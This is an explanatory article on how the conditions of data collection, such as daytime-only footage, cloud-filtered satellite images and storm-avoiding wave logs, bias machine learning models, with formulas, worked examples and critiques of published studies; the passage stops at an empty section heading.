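# How the conditions of data collection bias machine learning systems

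## Sampling error and the bias that more data do not remove

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. Developers gather records such as photographs, scans or instrument readings, label each with the right answer, and run an algorithm that adjusts the program until its outputs match those answers. The resulting program depends on which records they used, and therefore on when people collected them, with what equipment and in what weather. For example, a pedestrian detector for cars built only from daytime footage misses more people at night, when it also has to work.

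George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, compared how well detectors trained on daytime images find pedestrians by day and at night. They trained two detectors, Pedestron and YOLO, on the daytime part of EuroCity Persons, a set of 47,300 street images from cameras on vehicles in 31 European cities. They measured the miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians a detector fails to find, averaged over sensitivity settings that allow between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image. Pedestron missed 14% by day and 20% at night, while YOLO missed 15% and 19%. On the benchmark's "Reasonable" subset, which leaves out the smallest and most hidden pedestrians, the miss rate more than doubled at night, from 4% to 11% for Pedestron and from 4% to 10% for YOLO.

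George and colleagues then trained both detectors further on 4,000 real night images. Pedestron's overall miss rate at night fell to 14%, the same as its daytime rate, and YOLO's fell to 16%. On the Reasonable subset, both detectors' miss rates fell to 7% and stayed there, above their daytime rate of 4%. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to darkness itself, since a dark coat on a dark road is hard to see whatever the training data. The 4,000 images may also have been too few, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

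Further training also adds data, so quantity alone might explain the improvement. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) compares models trained on daytime pictures of traffic signs, on night pictures, and on daytime pictures plus a set of night pictures, matched in size so that volume alone could not explain the results. The day-only models performed badly at night in every architecture tested, and performance recovered with both of the other training sets.

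### The terms

A model is the finished program, and the examples used to make it are its training data. Each example has an answer attached, called its label. For a pedestrian detector, the label is a box around every person in the picture. Test data are labelled examples that the developers hold back during training to see how the model does on pictures it did not learn from.

In statistics, a population is everything one wants to draw a conclusion about. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) define the population for a vision system as every image the model could receive in use, and the model's true accuracy as its average accuracy over all of them. No one can measure this directly because there are too many images. They cite 10^400 as a very conservative lower bound on the number of 1,200 by 1,200 pixel colour photographs that a camera could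 capture. Developers therefore work with a sample, a part of the population used to represent the whole.

In a random sample, members of the population are selected by chance, and every member has some chance of being selected. Drawing such a sample takes work. HRDAG's *Yes, Your Dataset is Probably Biased* (2026), from a group that applies statistics to human rights cases, describes a project in which researchers mapped a warehouse full of documents and drew thousands of them from different locations over many months to make defensible claims about the full archive. Driving footage is seldom collected this way, since it covers only the places where the cars went and the hours when someone was driving them.

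Sampling error is the chance difference between a random sample and its population, and it has no preferred direction. A thousand street scenes drawn at random might include slightly too many cyclists one time and slightly too few the next. Other things being equal, the error should generally fall as the sample grows, according to Statistics Canada's *Methodology of the Canadian Labour Force Survey*. Systematic bias is an error in a constant direction that comes from how people gathered the data. A larger sample gathered in the same way has the same bias. Statistics Canada's *Data accuracy and quality* states this without qualification for systematic errors in surveys.

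The collection regime is all the conditions under which people gathered the data: time, place, weather, instrument, settings, operator, and the rules for keeping or discarding records. The target conditions are those under which the trained system will operate. Coverage is whether, and how densely, the training data include each target condition.

Coverage is easy to misjudge from a dataset alone. *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, part of the documentation for the dataset analysis tool DataEval, gives the example of vehicle pictures collected in urban, suburban and rural daylight, with one campaign for each setting. An analysis of the pictures might find all three conditions well represented, even though the dataset has no night pictures. Noticing that gap requires a list of target conditions that doesn't come from the pictures themselves.

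Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a severe example, in which a small detector trained only on daytime images reached a mean average precision of 31.8% on a night-only test. Mean average precision is a score out of 100% that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. The paper attributes the result to covariate shift, the kind of distribution shift in which the inputs change, here from day to night images, but the right answer for any given input does not.

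### Why the error stops shrinking

A short formula separates the part of an error that more data remove from the part that they leave alone. Let μ be the true value one wants, and let m be the average of n readings. If one could repeat the whole exercise many times, m would come out a little different each time and would vary around some central value, E[m]. The distance from the truth splits in two:

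m − μ = (m − E[m]) + (E[m] − μ)

The first bracket is chance and averages zero. The second is a constant, the bias. Square both sides and average over the repetitions, and the cross term vanishes because of that zero. What remains is the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance/n

The variance is for a single reading under the collection regime, and the formula assumes that the readings are independent. Only the second term contains n.

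At a hypothetical weather station, the temperature follows 15 + 6 cos(2π(h − 14)/24) °C, where h is the hour of the day. It ranges from 9 °C at 02:00 to 21 °C at 14:00 and averages 15 °C over 24 hours. An observer reads the thermometer at random moments, but only between 08:00 and 20:00. The cosine averages 2/π, or about 0.64, over those hours, so the recorded mean tends to 15 + 6 × 0.64, or 18.8 °C. The bias is therefore 3.8 °C, and its square is 14.6 °C². A single daytime reading has a variance of 3.4 °C². If the observer instead took readings at random moments throughout the day and night, the bias would be zero and a single reading would have a variance of 18 °C².

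The table gives the typical error of the average, meaning the square root of the mean squared error.

| Number of readings | Read 08:00–20:00 only | Read at random over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 °C | 4.2 °C |
| 2 | 4.0 °C | 3.0 °C |
| 10 | 3.9 °C | 1.3 °C |
| 100 | 3.8 °C | 0.4 °C |
| 10,000 | 3.8 °C | 0.04 °C |

With one reading each, the two observers' estimates are equally accurate. From the second reading on, the observer who also takes readings at night is more accurate, and two of her readings give a better estimate than ten thousand of his.

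This bias is hard to notice in practice because the daytime record looks so good. Statistics Canada describes the common rule for a 95% confidence interval as the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. For 10,000 daytime readings, the rule gives an interval of 18.78 to 18.86 °C, but the true mean is nearly four degrees outside it. The daytime observer also has no odd values to make him suspicious, because he never sees a temperature below 15 °C.

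The size of the population does not appear in the formula. Goldman and Tsotsos ask whether a billion images would be enough if the population held 10^20. If the images were a random sample, they would be plenty, since a billion independent draws would estimate a model's accuracy to within about two thousandths of a percentage point. The worry is justified for existing image collections, which were not drawn at random, and Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that making those larger will not help. They also call dataset bias unsolvable, because a collection will differ greatly from a random sample however many factors its curator controls. This seems too strong, because a departure from random sampling adds to the bias term only if it is related to the quantity being estimated. If the observer had read his thermometer around the clock but only on odd-numbered dates, his average would still have been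 accurate.

*Effects of Biases in Geometric and Physics-Based Imaging Attributes on Classification Performance* (2025) suggests a hypothetical effect that it has not measured: more data could even make a model worse along a biased dimension, for instance when every available way of gathering the data shares the same fault. This does not happen in the thermometer example, where the error levels off and never rises.

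The independence assumption may not hold either. Two temperature readings taken a minute apart are nearly identical, as are neighbouring frames of a video. A thousand frames from one drive carry much less information than a thousand frames from a thousand drives, so even the sampling error shrinks more slowly as images are added than it would if the images were independent.

### From an average to a trained model

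Unlike a simple average, a model can sometimes go beyond its data. If the observer knew that the temperature followed a cosine with a 24-hour period, he could work out the whole curve, including the night, from three exact daytime readings and arrive at the correct 15 °C. But that knowledge comes from outside the readings, and he could not tell from the daytime readings if a real night departed from the curve.

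Object detectors get similar help, up to a point, from general training on other images and from methods that discourage them from relying on the look of one condition. *GIFT* (2026) presents a method for detectors that are trained only on sunny daytime scenes but used in other conditions too. Its mean average precision was 76% on sunny days, 63.3% on clear nights, 58.3% in daytime fog and 49.9% on rainy nights. The last three figures were improvements on earlier methods. Rain and darkness hide things from any camera, so missing training data cannot explain the full 26-point gap between the best and worst conditions. Still, such a large drop, even with a method built to prevent it, suggests that extrapolating to new conditions is a poor substitute for training on data from them.

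Robotics has the most direct comparison between more data of the same kind and data from new conditions. In imitation learning, a robot learns a task from human demonstrations. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) separately varied the number of demonstrations and the number of environments and objects used in them. New pairings of environment and object considerably improved performance in unfamiliar places. Extra demonstrations within the same pairings soon stopped helping, and robots trained on a quarter of the demonstrations did about as well as robots trained on all of them.

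*Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) found an effect in the same direction in two further tasks, throwing away rubbish and fetching a drink, across 76 trained control programs. With more kinds of object in training, the robots also needed fewer demonstrations per object. The gains from variety shrank as variety increased, partly because a success score cannot go above 100%. These experiments varied objects and rooms, so they provide little direct evidence about lighting or weather, but the pattern is what we would expect from the formula.

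### What "non-statistical bias" means

Statisticians have long studied errors like the thermometer's as part of a wider family they call non-sampling error, so the name "non-statistical bias", which people sometimes use, is unfortunate. Non-sampling error includes everything that pushes a survey's results away from the truth other than chance in selecting the sample, and it can affect a full census as well as a sample. Statistics Canada divides it into random errors, which tend to cancel out in a large sample, and systematic errors, which do not. One of its causes is undercoverage, the omission of units that belong in the population. A driving dataset without any nights has undercoverage.

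Official bodies classify unrepresentative sampling differently. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Types of error* (2023) lists non-random sampling among the causes of sampling error, so the daytime thermometer's error would count as sampling error rather than bias. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST, put unrepresentative samples under "statistical and computational" bias. They use a separate category, "systemic" bias, for institutional practices that favour some social groups over others, which is different from systematic bias.

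"Non-statistical" error can only sensibly mean error that is not due to chance. HRDAG points out that "bias" suggests malice in everyday use, but in statistics it describes a systematic difference between the population and the observed sample. An observer who stops reading his thermometer at eight in the evening can bias the record without doing anything wrong.

### Four routes from the regime to the model

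The way data are collected can affect a model in four ways. First, some target conditions may be absent from the training data or rare in them. *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* (2021) notes that many environmental sensors need sunlight, so observations of many phenomena are sparse at night. Second, records may be missing because of the value they would have contained, as when a clinic does not record a test result because it was normal, an example that *Effects of Biases in Geometric and Physics-Based Imaging Attributes on Classification Performance* takes from a 1979 catalogue of biases in medical research. Third, instruments and the people who operate them affect the data. For example, a different exposure time or lens changes the picture of the same street. Fourth, conditions may differ between the classes a model has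 to tell apart, or between groups being compared, and a model can then use the condition as a shortcut to the answer. *ICON$^2$* (2023) found such a difference in driving data, where disproportionately many night images came from low-income regions.

A single dataset can have several of these problems at once. Footage shot only in daytime contains no night scenes, and cameras also tend to use longer exposures and amplify the signal more after dark. A detector trained on that footage and used at night therefore encounters both unfamiliar scenes and unfamiliar camera settings, and its miss rate alone does not show how much each contributes to its errors.

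### When a narrow regime does no harm

There are often good reasons to collect data under narrow conditions. George and colleagues describe representative night-time collection, across locations, cameras and kinds of lighting, as costly and hard to scale. Sending drivers out on icy roads after midnight to film pedestrians is also dangerous. Annotators cannot draw reliable boxes around people they cannot make out, and a large set of bad labels may be less useful than a small set of good ones.

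Limiting the range of data can also help an experiment isolate one variable. George and colleagues wanted to vary only the lighting, so they decided against combining the daytime images of EuroCity Persons with NightOwls, a dataset consisting entirely of night images. The two datasets also differ in image characteristics and annotation rules.

Whether a collection regime does harm depends on what the data are used for. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) warned in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* that video for training self-driving systems may not generalise to other locations or conditions. This matters much less for a shuttle bus that runs only in daylight on the streets where its developers filmed. Likewise, 18.8 °C is the correct average temperature between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and it has a bias of 3.8 °C only as an estimate of the average for the whole day.

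Goldman and Tsotsos make the same point with X-rays. If a hospital's X-rays do not change much from year to year, all those it takes in one year can serve as a random sample of its images, but not of the images at any other hospital.

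## Conditions never or seldom recorded: night, bad weather and cloud

Large public collections of photographs contain few night pictures. COCO has more than 330,000 everyday photographs, and many developers use it to train and compare object detectors. *A Study on Data Selection for Object Detection in Various Lighting Conditions* (Lin, Parsi and colleagues, 2024) reports that less than 2% of them were taken in low light. It also lists four widely used driving datasets (KITTI, WoodScape, Cityscapes and Caltech Pedestrian) that have no annotated low-light pictures. Yet according to figures it cites, about a quarter of travel and nearly half of fatal collisions happen at night.

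### Why the records are missing

At night a car's camera depends on street lamps and headlamps for light. Low beams reach about 50 metres and high beams about 150, according to Lin and colleagues, while a fast car may need more than 100 metres to stop. Satellites that photograph the ground in reflected sunlight get nothing useful from the night side of the Earth.

Many of these satellites also pass overhead at a fixed hour. They fly in a sun-synchronous orbit, whose plane turns by about one degree a day to keep pace with the Sun, so the satellite crosses any given latitude at nearly the same local solar time on every pass. For Sentinel-2, the European satellites behind many training sets, that time is mid-morning. This keeps the sun at a similar angle in pictures taken a few weeks apart, so a difference between them is more likely to be a change on the ground. But it also leaves the archive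 without late-afternoon pictures of the same places, and more years of passes would not add any. Weather satellites such as Meteosat avoid this gap by staying above one point on the equator and taking pictures every few minutes, but they record less detail. Their pixels are at least 500 metres across, compared with 10 metres for the sharpest Sentinel-2 bands.

Crews that film on the ground for a dataset tend to go out in daylight, which is safer and cheaper. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) avoided this bias by using dashcam videos uploaded by tens of thousands of drivers in the United States, who were out at night anyway. Its 100,000 driving clips, each 40 seconds long, come from more than 50,000 rides, with roughly equal numbers from day and night. Among the labelled images, Lin and colleagues count about 42,000 from daytime, 32,000 from night and 6,000 from dusk or dawn. BDD100K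 is therefore one of the few datasets with which researchers can compare training on day and night data while everything else stays nearly the same.

Satellites do photograph cloudy scenes, but people then discard the images. Clouds cover around 55% of the land surface at any time, according to *CBEN* (Stricker, Iwamura and Kise, 2026), but the standard practice in machine learning is to select images from days with almost no cloud. This is reasonable because nobody can label the ground beneath an opaque cloud from an optical image, and a model trained to label cloud-covered ground as "pasture" may wrongly learn to associate cloud with pasture.

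Satellite image datasets set different limits on cloud cover. BigEarthNet, a collection for classifying land use in Europe, includes only images with less than 1% cloud. The limit is 10% for SSL4EO-S12, a worldwide collection of unlabelled images, and 20% for a similar collection from the American Landsat satellites. Sen1Floods11, a dataset for mapping floods, also excludes cloudy images, although floods often come with heavy cloud.

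Difficulty of labelling cannot be the whole explanation, because builders of unlabelled datasets also filter out cloud. For the commercial part of *EarthView*, Velazquez, Rodriguez López and colleagues (2025) kept 3,758 satellite captures, all with less than 30% cloud. For the Sentinel-2 part, they chose 500 of more than 670 candidate regions in each large tile, partly on the basis of cloud cover. They also compared several sequences of dates for each location, using the percentage of cloud as a measure of quality. The commercial captures all date from July to December 2022, so none shows the ground between January and June.

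### What training does where there are no data

During training, a loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible. Suppose that a share p of the examples are night pictures and the rest are from daytime. The average then splits in two:

average loss = (1 − p) × (average loss by day) + p × (average loss at night)

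If the training data contains no night pictures, the loss doesn't measure how a model behaves at night. Two models with the same outputs on every daytime picture have the same loss, even if one works better at night, so training doesn't favour the better one. Performance at night then depends on the network's design, its random starting values, and how well daytime patterns carry over. These patterns often carry over fairly well, since a car has much the same outline after dark.

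If p is small but not zero, the result depends on how flexible the model is. Take a hypothetical detector with a single adjustable setting t, such as the contrast at which it accepts an edge. Its best value is a by day and b at night, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value. The average loss is then

(1 − p)(t − a)² + p(t − b)²

and the smallest value comes at t = (1 − p)a + pb. At night this setting is wrong by (1 − p) times the distance between a and b. With 5% night pictures, it is wrong by 95% of that distance, almost as badly as if there had been no night pictures at all. Collecting ten times as many pictures with the same 5% share would leave it exactly where it was.

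A large neural network can learn one behaviour for dark pictures and another for bright ones, so the number of night pictures may matter more than their share of the training data. Developers can also give night pictures more weight in the loss, but this doesn't help if the training data has none.

### Lost information and missing training

A detector can do badly at night because darkness removes information from the picture, or because its training data included too few night pictures. The first problem requires better lamps or another kind of sensor, and the second requires more night pictures in the training data.

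The control is a detector trained on night pictures, equal in number to the daytime pictures, and tested on the same night scenes. Let A be the score of the day-trained detector by day, B its score at night, and C the score of the night-trained detector at night. The drop at night is then

A − B = (C − B) + (A − C)

C − B is the part that night training recovers. A − C is what remains, and it includes the information lost to darkness.

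The scores are average precision. A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence level. Precision is the share of its boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall for one class of object. mAP50 is the mean of average precision over all classes, counting a box as right if it has the correct class and overlaps the true box by at least 50%. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

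In the paper that introduced BDD100K, Yu and colleagues trained the same detector, Faster R-CNN, separately on 30,000 daytime images, 30,000 non-daytime images and 30,000 images drawn at random from both. Their score is stricter than mAP50 because it also rewards tighter boxes. In *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026) used eight versions of the YOLO detector. For each version, they trained a day model and a night model on about 25,000 images each and tested both on 3,929 images per condition. They also trained a joint model on both sets, which gave it twice as many images.

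| Detector | Day-trained, tested by day (A) | Day-trained, tested at night (B) | Night-trained, tested at night (C) | Trained on both, tested at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Yu and colleagues | 30.6 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| YOLOv7-tiny, Pavlitska and colleagues | 46.5 | 34.9 | 43.2 | 45.8 |
| YOLOv9-E, Pavlitska and colleagues | 59.5 | 51.2 | 53.4 | 56.0 |
| Mean of all eight YOLO versions | 56.3 | 46.3 | 51.0 | 53.7 |

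Averaged over the eight YOLO versions, the day-trained models lost 9.9 points at night, and night training recovered 4.7 points, just under half of that loss. The share recovered ranged from about a quarter for YOLOv9-E, one of the larger models, to 71% for YOLOv7-tiny, the smallest. It was also about a quarter for Yu and colleagues' detector (1.7 of 7.0 points). Their non-daytime images include dusk and dawn, which may explain some of the difference. When Pavlitska and colleagues tested their day-trained models on dusk and dawn images, the scores stayed within about two points of the daytime ones.

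Darkness alone does not explain the remaining points. In every version, the joint YOLO models beat the night-trained ones at night by 2 to 4 points, and the only difference was that they also trained on daytime pictures. Part of the remainder therefore came from a shortage of training examples of any kind. When Yu and colleagues trained detectors on equal numbers of images, those trained on the mixed set still did slightly better at night than those trained on the non-daytime set. A − C is best read as an upper limit on the points lost to darkness, and even that assumes that night scenes are otherwise as easy as daytime ones and that annotators labelled them equally well.

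Testing night-trained models on daytime images shows the effect of missing training data more clearly than the reverse test, because poor light cannot explain the errors. On daytime images, Pavlitska and colleagues' night-trained models scored 9 to 14 points below the day-trained ones. They also scored 3 to 11 points lower on daytime images than on night images, although the daytime images contained more information. Yu and colleagues found a smaller gap of 4.7 points on daytime images, and the non-daytime version of their detector did about equally well on daytime and non-daytime images.

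In these experiments, training on daytime pictures transferred better to night than the reverse. A plausible reason is that daytime pictures show shapes and textures in more detail, and a model can use some of what it learned from them to recognize a vehicle at night from only a silhouette and two tail lights.

When the training data covered both day and night, little of the gap was left. The joint models scored only 0.6 to 3.7 points lower at night than by day. YOLOv7-tiny scored 46.4 by day and 45.8 at night, a drop of 0.6 points, whereas the day-trained version lost 11.6.

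Some information is lost at night, however. Lin and colleagues cite a comparison by Neumann and others in which no pedestrian detector did well at night, even after training on night images. They also cite Xiao and others, who found that most methods of brightening dark pictures made them look better without helping detectors. This makes sense, because brightening multiplies whatever the sensor recorded, including the noise, and cannot add a pedestrian the sensor did not record.

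### How many night pictures are enough

Lin and colleagues drew five training sets of 32,000 images each from BDD100K, with daytime shares of 100%, 70%, 50%, 30% and zero. They kept the mix of object classes as constant as they could, so that a set with more night images would not also have, for example, fewer trucks. They trained a small YOLO detector from scratch on each set and tested it on 5,000 images each from day, night, a mixture of the two, and dusk or dawn.

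The first images added from the missing condition helped most. Replacing about 10,000 images in the all-daytime set with night images improved performance at night by 10%, and replacing the same number in the all-night set with daytime images improved performance by day by 16%. An even split of day and night images worked best overall, and the trend was similar with three other detectors.

Lin and colleagues recommend training a detector on a single condition if it will work only in that condition, since the all-day set did best by day and the all-night set did best at night. In Yu and colleagues' study, however, the random mixture beat the non-daytime set on non-daytime images. The margin was only 0.7 points, and the two studies used different detectors and definitions of night, so the conflict may mean little. Still, it suggests that someone building a night-only detector should try adding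 daytime pictures before ruling them out. The case for adding them is much stronger when night pictures are scarce, as the joint YOLO models show.

Another finding by Lin and colleagues, that the 50% mixture beat the 70% daytime mixture on daytime images, deserves some doubt. They take it as a sign that careful selection can matter more than quantity. They report a standard error below 0.005, but it comes from resampling the test images, so it doesn't include the variation between training runs of the same detector from different random starting values. That variation could easily produce a small reversal between neighbouring mixtures.

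Lin and colleagues also added about 3,500 dusk and dawn images to each training set, and performance improved in every condition. The detector trained without daytime images improved most, by 7.6%. They describe twilight as a bridge between day and night, which is plausible, but the added images made each training set about 11% larger, so some of the gain could come from having more data.

### Five detectors trained on clear days

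None of these experiments covers rain, snow or fog. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) tested all three, along with night, in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained five detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people, using 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then measured mAP50 on other clear daytime images from BDD100K and on images of bad weather and night from a different dataset, ACDC.

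The detectors scored 50% to 63% lower at night than in clear weather, 19% to 35% lower in rain and 16% to 24% lower in snow. Fog lowered one detector's score by 3% and barely affected the other four. Mahin and colleagues conclude that illumination is the main limit on camera-based detection, and that detection worsened most for the buses and trucks in their test because of the vehicles' size and structure.

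The night mAP50 figure is much less reliable than it looks. The 487 night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people, but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Because mAP50 is an unweighted average over classes, the 22 trucks affect it as much as the 2,000 cars. Each of the study's three YOLO detectors found five of the trucks, and finding one more would have raised its truck recall by 4.5 percentage points.

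At night the detectors lost 22% to 34% of their score for cars and 35% to 49% for people, but 77% to 88% for buses and 73% to 91% for trucks. YOLO11m, the detector with the best clear-weather score, lost 54% with all classes weighted equally, but 26% with classes weighted by the number of objects in the night images. Neither weighting is wrong, and a city with many buses has good reason to care about buses. But the finding that night halves the performance of detectors depends heavily on the results for a few dozen buses and trucks.

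The change of dataset is a bigger problem. ACDC was recorded in other places with other cameras, so the comparison mixes the effect of weather with every other difference between the two datasets. Fog and snow are unlikely to make vehicles easier to find, yet YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog than in clear weather, 68.8% against 68.2%, and YOLOv8n's score for buses rose from 54% to 66%, on a total of 23 buses. Four of the five detectors also did at least as well on cars in snow as in clear weather.

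More likely, the ACDC pictures are easier in some other respect, such as vehicle size or camera quality, and this offset part of the harm from weather. If so, fog and night both do more harm than the figures suggest. Testing on clear daytime pictures taken on the same routes and with the same camera as the foggy ones would have shown whether this is so. The study also has no night-trained detector, so we cannot tell how much of the loss came from a lack of night training.

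Mahin and colleagues also used the expected calibration error to test whether the detectors' confidence remained trustworthy. To calculate it, they grouped each detector's boxes by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of boxes that were right, and averaged the differences. The error is zero when the two match in every group, so that boxes with 70% confidence, for example, are right 70% of the time. The YOLO detectors had errors below 0.03 in all conditions, which Mahin and colleagues interpreted as stable reliability even in poor visibility.

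This measure of calibration error covers only the boxes that a detector drew, so it leaves out any pedestrian the detector missed entirely. YOLO11m's calibration error improved from 0.021 on clear days to 0.014 at night, even though its recall for people fell from 55% to 36%. A braking system depends on the probability that the road ahead is empty, which this measure does not assess.

### Clouds over satellite pictures

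Stricker and colleagues ran the missing control for cloud by building CloudyBigEarthNet, a cloudy counterpart to BigEarthNet. For each clear picture, they looked up how cloudy that place usually is in that month and downloaded the Sentinel-2 picture closest in date with roughly that amount of cloud. Cloud cover averaged 65%. They kept the original labels, assuming that the land cover had not changed between the two pictures. The paired pictures are nine days apart on average and 40 days at most, so this assumption seems safe for categories as broad as forest or town.

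Both versions include radar as well as optical pictures. A radar satellite sends out microwaves and records the echo, so it can work in the dark and through cloud. Radar pictures are harder to interpret, though, and usually less informative about land use.

Stricker and colleagues first trained three models, each with a different method, on unlabelled, nearly cloud-free pictures. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further for the task at hand), once on the clear version and once on the cloudy one. The scores are average precision in per cent for naming the kinds of land in a picture, without any boxes.

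| Preparation method | Tuned on clear, tested on clear | Tuned on clear, tested on cloudy | Tuned on cloudy, tested on cloudy | Tuned on cloudy, tested on clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 79.6 | 51.5 | 72.5 | 75.3 |
| MoCo v3 | 60.9 | 37.1 | 54.3 | 54.8 |
| Masked autoencoder | 73.7 | 40.4 | 69.1 | 69.7 |

The models tuned on clear pictures lost between 24 and 33 points on cloudy ones. Tuning on cloudy pictures recovered 17 to 29 of those points, or 72% to 86% of the loss, but lowered scores on clear pictures by 4 to 6 points. This tradeoff makes more sense for mapping a flood, when users can't wait for a clear day, than for mapping forests once a year.

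The recovery is larger than for night driving, probably because radar still shows the ground when clouds hide it completely from the optical sensor. The models tuned on clear pictures had the same radar data but got little benefit from it when clouds appeared. The optical picture was always good in their training, so learning to work without it would have done little to reduce the loss. An extra sensor does not protect a system against bad conditions unless the training data include those conditions.

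This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not prove it. None of the twelve evaluations used radar alone or optical pictures alone, so we do not know how much of the recovery came from radar rather than from gaps between the clouds. The cloudy pictures were also taken an average of nine days apart from their paired radar images, compared with 21 hours for the clear ones. Models tuned on clear pictures had no exposure to such mismatched pairs, but that seems unlikely to explain more than a small part of the 24-point loss.

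Surprisingly, the masked autoencoder suffered the largest loss of the three, although its training resembles what clouds do. The network learns to fill in pictures that have 70% of their area hidden in small squares. Stricker and colleagues suggest that random squares leave something visible in every part of the scene, whereas a cloud covers a whole connected region. Artificial damage that looks realistic to a person may be quite different from the real condition, and only a test on real cloudy pictures could have shown this.

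### When clear sky is the rare condition

Even an easy condition can be rare in training data. Completely clear days are scarce in Estonia, and they supplied 4.7% of the training samples in *Meteosat Third Generation Imagery Improves CNN-Based SSI Retrieval* (2026). Pribõtkin, Post and Toll trained neural networks to estimate from satellite pictures how much solar power reaches the ground, in watts per square metre. One network used pictures from an older Meteosat satellite and another used sharper pictures from its successor. They tested both networks against instruments at eight weather stations, each time using a station and a year that were both left out of training. They also compared the networks with SARAH-3, an existing product that calculates the same quantity from physical principles.

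Under overcast skies, the networks' typical errors were 21% and 28% smaller than SARAH-3's. On clear days, their errors were larger than SARAH-3's at all eight stations, by 35% and 54% on average. With only eight stations, these clear-sky differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

In absolute terms, the networks still made their smallest errors on clear days, 44 and 49 watts per square metre, compared with about 100 on cloudy days. But clear skies are an easy case, and SARAH-3's error was 32. Anyone who looked only at the networks' errors in each type of weather would have concluded that they were strongest under clear skies.

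Two further measurements fit the idea that the training data constrained the networks too little under clear skies. Pribõtkin and colleagues trained each network five times from different random starting values. Its clear-sky error varied by 30% to 32% between runs, compared with 5% to 11% for other skies. As the loss formula would lead us to expect, networks that give similar results where there are plenty of data can give different results where there are few. The clear-sky errors were also mostly in one direction. The average signed error was 60% to 70% as large as the average absolute error, compared with 22% to 24% over all skies.

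Pribõtkin and colleagues suggest the scarcity of clear days as only one possible cause. Under a clear sky, the brightness of the ground affects the satellite picture more, and the ground at a new station may differ from the ground at the training stations. Haze and water vapour also matter more on clear days, and the satellite channels in the study may not capture them well. SARAH-3 averages over squares more than five kilometres wide, which causes little error when the whole square is in sunshine, so it is harder to outperform on clear days. Training the same networks with different shares of clear days would help separate these explanations. I expect scarcity to be part of the cause, because differences in the ground do not obviously explain why retraining the same network changes its clear-sky error so much.

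### Storms stronger than those on record

Weather forecasting has the same problem with extremes. AI weather models learn from records of past weather, which contain few of the most violent storms. Sun and colleagues examined this problem in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. A grey swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data may not include one. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites this paper among the work behind a wider concern that AI models forecast well only in conditions that their training data represent well.

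Such a storm may be stronger than any in the training data, from any part of the world, so the model has to extrapolate from weaker storms. Or it may be new only to its own region and resemble storms in other oceans. Records from other oceans can help only in the second case, and only if the model has learned features of storms that do not depend on location.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* also reports more encouraging results from a comparison of three recent AI models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The AI models in operational use improved cyclone forecasts in several respects. Their relative advantage over a leading physics-based system was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole, as measured by a score that compares the whole range of forecast outcomes with what happened. So these models forecast cyclones well even though cyclones are relatively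 rare. But the weather record does include cyclones, and these results don't show how well a model would forecast one stronger than any it was trained on.

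## Observations missing because of the value being measured

A ship's crew that avoids storms records fewer high waves than the sea produces. This is called selection on the outcome, which means that the chance that a record exists depends on the quantity to be predicted, in this case wave height. It can do more harm than an ordinary gap in coverage, such as a lack of night pictures in a driving dataset, because the model can go wrong even in conditions that its training data include.

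### Three kinds of missing record

Statisticians classify missing records by what their absence depends on, following Donald Rubin's 1976 work. Suppose we know the wind speed x at every moment, but the wave height y only when the crew measured it.

Records are missing completely at random if the chance of a measurement does not depend on the wind or the waves, as when the wave gauge occasionally fails for unrelated reasons. They are missing at random given the wind if the chance depends on the wind but, among moments with the same wind, not on wave height. This happens when a crew takes half as many readings in strong wind, however high the waves are. The name "missing at random" is misleading because such gaps can be very regular. Records are missing not at random if the chance still depends on wave height among moments with the same wind.

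A model that predicts waves from wind learns how wave heights are distributed at each wind speed in the log. Bayes' rule relates this distribution to the true one:

p(y | x, recorded) = p(y | x) × P(recorded | x, y) / P(recorded | x)

If records are missing at random given x, the two probabilities on the right are equal and cancel. The model then learns the true relation at every wind speed with enough records. If records are missing not at random, the ratio varies with wave height, and the model learns a distorted relation.

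Suppose that in moderate wind the waves are 1 m or 2 m high, equally often, and the crew measures all of them. In strong wind they are 3 m or 5 m high, again equally often, but the crew measures 80% of the 3 m waves and 20% of the 5 m ones. The log then has plenty of strong-wind data, covering half of all such moments, but the average height recorded is 3.4 m, while the true average is 4 m. A model trained on this log would learn that waves rise by 1.9 m from moderate to strong wind, when they rise by 2.5 m.

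If the crew had measured a random half of the strong-wind moments, the average wave height recorded in strong wind would have been 4 m and the model would have been right. The average over the whole log would still have been too low, because it would have included too few strong-wind measurements. Choosing when to measure based only on the wind distorts the overall average but not the relation between wind and waves.

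A reader cannot tell from the log alone which kind of gap it has. In both versions the crew measured half of the strong-wind moments, and telling the versions apart would require measurements of the waves the crew missed.

### How a small correlation wastes a large dataset

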